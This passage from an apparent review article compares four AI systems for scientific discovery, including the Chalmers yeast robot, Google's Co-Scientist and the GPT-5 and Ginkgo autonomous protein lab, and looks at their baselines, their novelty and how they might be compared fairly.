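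Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations, which were mostly synergistic in one cell line and showed a mix of synergy and antagonism in a second. In a project on liver scarring, experts chose three of Co-Scientist's hypotheses. Drugs based on two of them reduced scarring in organoids, which are small clusters of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory.

In another test, which involved no new experiment, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread among so many species of bacteria. They had already found an answer but had not published it. After two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses tails from different viruses. This kind of test is good because the answer is fixed before the system responds, but the microbiologists tested only one question.

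None of these laboratory results determined what Co-Scientist proposed next. The second set of leukaemia drugs did not build on the first, and Gottweis and colleagues list learning from experimental feedback as future work.

### 36,000 experiments without living cells

OpenAI and Ginkgo instead wanted to make protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis. This method uses the protein-making machinery of cells in a mixture outside them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* notes that these mixtures have many interacting components and that the direction of a change's effect "isn't always obvious". The Chalmers group had the same difficulty with amino acids and stressors.

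GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, Ginkgo's robots made them and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the data to design the next batch. According to R&D World, the laboratory ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the cost per gram of protein fell by 40% compared with the best earlier result, while the yield per litre rose by 27%. If both figures have the same baseline, the cost per litre of mixture was

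0.60 × 1.27 = 0.76

of what it had been. The mixture itself therefore became about 24% cheaper, and the rest of the saving came from getting more protein out of it.

This system has the most fully closed loop of the four. GPT-5 could be wrong about most mixtures and still make progress, because each new batch drew on the robots' measurements from the last. The Chalmers system tested each prediction once and, with one exception, moved on to an unrelated hypothesis. But OpenAI and Ginkgo were looking for a better recipe, and a recipe can improve without anyone learning why. A recipe tuned to one protein may also work less well for others. The Chalmers hypotheses are claims about how a cell works, which no single number can settle.

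### The four systems side by side

| | Chalmers | Robin | Co-Scientist | GPT-5 and Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of hypotheses | Formal rules and regression | Language models reading the literature | Language models reading the literature | A language model using earlier results |
| Who ran the experiments | Robots, with some help | People | People | Robots, with some help |
| What they tested | Eight hypotheses, plus one checked against existing data | Five or ten drugs, then a second set | Eight single drugs, seven combinations, three liver hypotheses | 36,000 experiments |
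| Test material | Yeast | Cultured retinal cells | Leukaemia cell lines, liver organoids | Cell machinery without living cells |
| Did results determine later experiments? | Once | Yes, in a second round | No | Yes, repeatedly |
| Outcomes reported | All nine | Chiefly the hits, in FutureHouse's account | Hits and failures among the drugs tested | Chiefly the overall improvement |

Co-Scientist's four hits from eight single drugs are not directly comparable with the two correct predictions from seven at Chalmers. Oncologists had filtered the leukaemia drugs, choosing five of 30 in the first round, while the Chalmers software took its hypotheses from the top of its own ranking. The tests also differed in difficulty. A leukaemia drug counted as a hit if it inhibited the cells, which many drugs will do at a high enough dose, whereas an amino acid had to change yeast's resistance in the direction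 the software had predicted.

All three systems that search for biological effects were tested without a baseline. The Chalmers group tested no random pairs of amino acids and stressors, and Gottweis and colleagues do not report testing any randomly chosen drugs. According to the commentary in Stuff, they also did not compare Co-Scientist with the specialised drug-repurposing programs that computational biologists have developed over decades. The earlier study of GPT-4 and breast cancer cells by King's group also lacked a baseline. Without such comparisons, a hit shows that a particular drug or nutrient had an effect, but it is little evidence of how well the system chooses what to test.

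Yeast should make this easier to fix. It grows overnight, needs no patient tissue and raises few safety concerns, so a laboratory can test many hypotheses, including random ones. The Chalmers group has not yet used this advantage. Its eight plates held about 640 cultures but tested only eight hypotheses, while Google's collaborators tested 18 of Co-Scientist's proposals on human cells. This is probably partly because the group used metabolomics, which provides more information about each culture than a growth curve but takes much more work.

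The Chalmers group publishes its negative results, which is valuable because the literature seldom contains them. Gottweis and colleagues list poor access to such results among Co-Scientist's limitations. A language model given only reports of successes can't identify ideas that somebody has already tried and found not to work. The Chalmers database records, in a form that other programs can search, that arginine did not protect yeast from lithium.

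### Do the systems only recombine known facts?

Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine wrote a commentary on Robin and Co-Scientist for Nature. According to Clinical Laboratory International, he observed that the hypotheses that held up in the two studies mostly recombine published facts, such as known drug mechanisms, and he left open whether such systems can go further. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) similarly describes most of the hypotheses as straightforward claims that "this drug will work for that".

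The examples support his view. Biologists had already linked ABCA1 to macular degeneration, and ripasudil was already an eye drug. KIRA6 blocks an enzyme that other researchers had already explored as a target in leukaemia, though they had not used KIRA6, and Co-Scientist itself rated the novelty of this idea as only moderate. Recombination can still be useful. If ripasudil helped patients, it would be valuable even though somebody could have worked out the idea from published research.

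The criticism applies only partly to the yeast work. The hypotheses came entirely from existing material, but the software combined databases of traits with another laboratory's measurements of amino acids, rather than combining published claims. A regression on a table of 4,678 strains can find that caffeine-resistant strains contain less arginine even if nobody has written this before. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) note in *AI for Biologists* that an agent's choices draw on a language model's knowledge, which is limited to what people have documented. At Chalmers, this limit applies to GPT-4o's experimental plans but not to the choice of amino acid and stressor.

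The results are harder to classify. Other researchers had already linked glutamate to tolerance of formic acid. Earlier work on TORC1 would have suggested that arginine helps yeast against caffeine, but arginine did harm. Lysine protected yeast against concentrated sugar, which contradicted the software's prediction, so that result cannot have been implicit in the hypothesis. The aminoadipate hypothesis came from the group's own new measurements.

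Elemento's description therefore fits the yeast hypotheses better than the results, although most of what is new in the results came from the experiments. Each result is also a small fact about one nutrient and one chemical at particular doses, and none describes a new kind of process in the cell.

*Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, asks whether AI scientists can infer new rules or only simple consequences of what they have already seen. The Chalmers system was not built to find new rules of biology. People fixed the form of its hypotheses in advance, so even a perfect version could report only that a certain trait goes with more or less of a certain amino acid.

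### Are logic and ontologies more reliable?

Brunnsåker and colleagues claim that their design "overcomes key limitations of standard agentic LLM systems" by making results easier to trace and audit and by reducing speculative output. They also write in the abstract that combining language models with logic "improves coherence and reliability".

The paper's main text does not directly compare the system with another agent system. It cites seven supplementary notes and five supplementary tables for details such as the hypothesis space, growing protocols, instrument settings and full statistics, but none for such a comparison. The claim therefore rests on the system's design, and some parts of the argument are stronger than others.

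The claim about tracing results is convincing, because the database lets a reader trace the arginine and caffeine experiment back to specific facts about individual strains, whereas a Co-Scientist rating comes from a series of debates between language models.

Formal records also make contradictions easier to find. Gottweis and colleagues write that Co-Scientist proposed binimetinib for patients starting treatment, because the drug had done poorly in heavily treated patients. Later, they praise the system for identifying frail, heavily treated patients as the right group for the drug, because it avoids a common interaction with antifungal medicines. The two proposals may be compatible, but the paper doesn't explain how. If each proposal were stored as a drug, a disease and a group of patients, a simple query would show the conflict.

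The claim about speculation is only partly right. Rule learning prevents a language model from inventing the facts behind a hypothesis, but a hypothesis based on real facts can still be a poor guess. The Chalmers system's predictions about direction were no more accurate than expected by chance. Its formal structure also did not prevent ordinary mistakes, such as choosing proline as a control for formic acid.

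Other agent systems also have checks. Ginkgo's software verified that each of GPT-5's designs was properly specified. Gottweis and colleagues removed parts of Co-Scientist to see what each contributed, and found that letting one agent search the literature effectively prevented hypotheses that looked new but were implausible. Searching the literature may therefore achieve some of what logic does in the Chalmers system. A fair comparison would compare the Chalmers system with systems like these rather than with a language model working alone.

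Part of that comparison would not need a laboratory. The group could give the same hypotheses to its own system and to a good agent that doesn't use formal logic or ontologies, with the same language model, stocks and safety rules for both. Biologists would then check the plans for missing controls, impossible doses and predictions in the wrong direction, without knowing which system had written each plan. If one system made serious mistakes in 10% of its plans and the other in 20%, about 200 plans from each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

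However, good plans do not guarantee good experiments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a study in which agents that could answer questions about a field were not reliably competent in the laboratory. The robots would therefore have to test hypotheses from both systems, along with a third set drawn at random. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that an AI scientist should determine whether a failed experiment contradicts the hypothesis or reflects a fault in the procedure. The comparison should count the two kinds of failure separately, since a system could avoid one and still be prone to the other.

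If one system predicted the direction of an effect correctly 70% of the time and the other 50%, the laboratory part would need about 93 significant interactions from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate of the first seven experiments, that would take about 130 plates per system, or 260 in total, not counting the random set. Those plates would hold about 21,000 cultures, fewer than the number of experiments that Ginkgo's robots ran in six months, though each yeast culture takes 20 hours to grow. The group could save time by measuring growth first and running metabolomics only on the plates where growth changed.

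The scoring would also have to separate new findings from old ones. A language model trained on the yeast literature could score well by proposing interactions that biologists have already published, while a system that works from tables of data might rediscover them. Specialists would need to search the literature for every pair before the robots began, and the group would then compare accuracy on the pairs for which the specialists found no published interaction.
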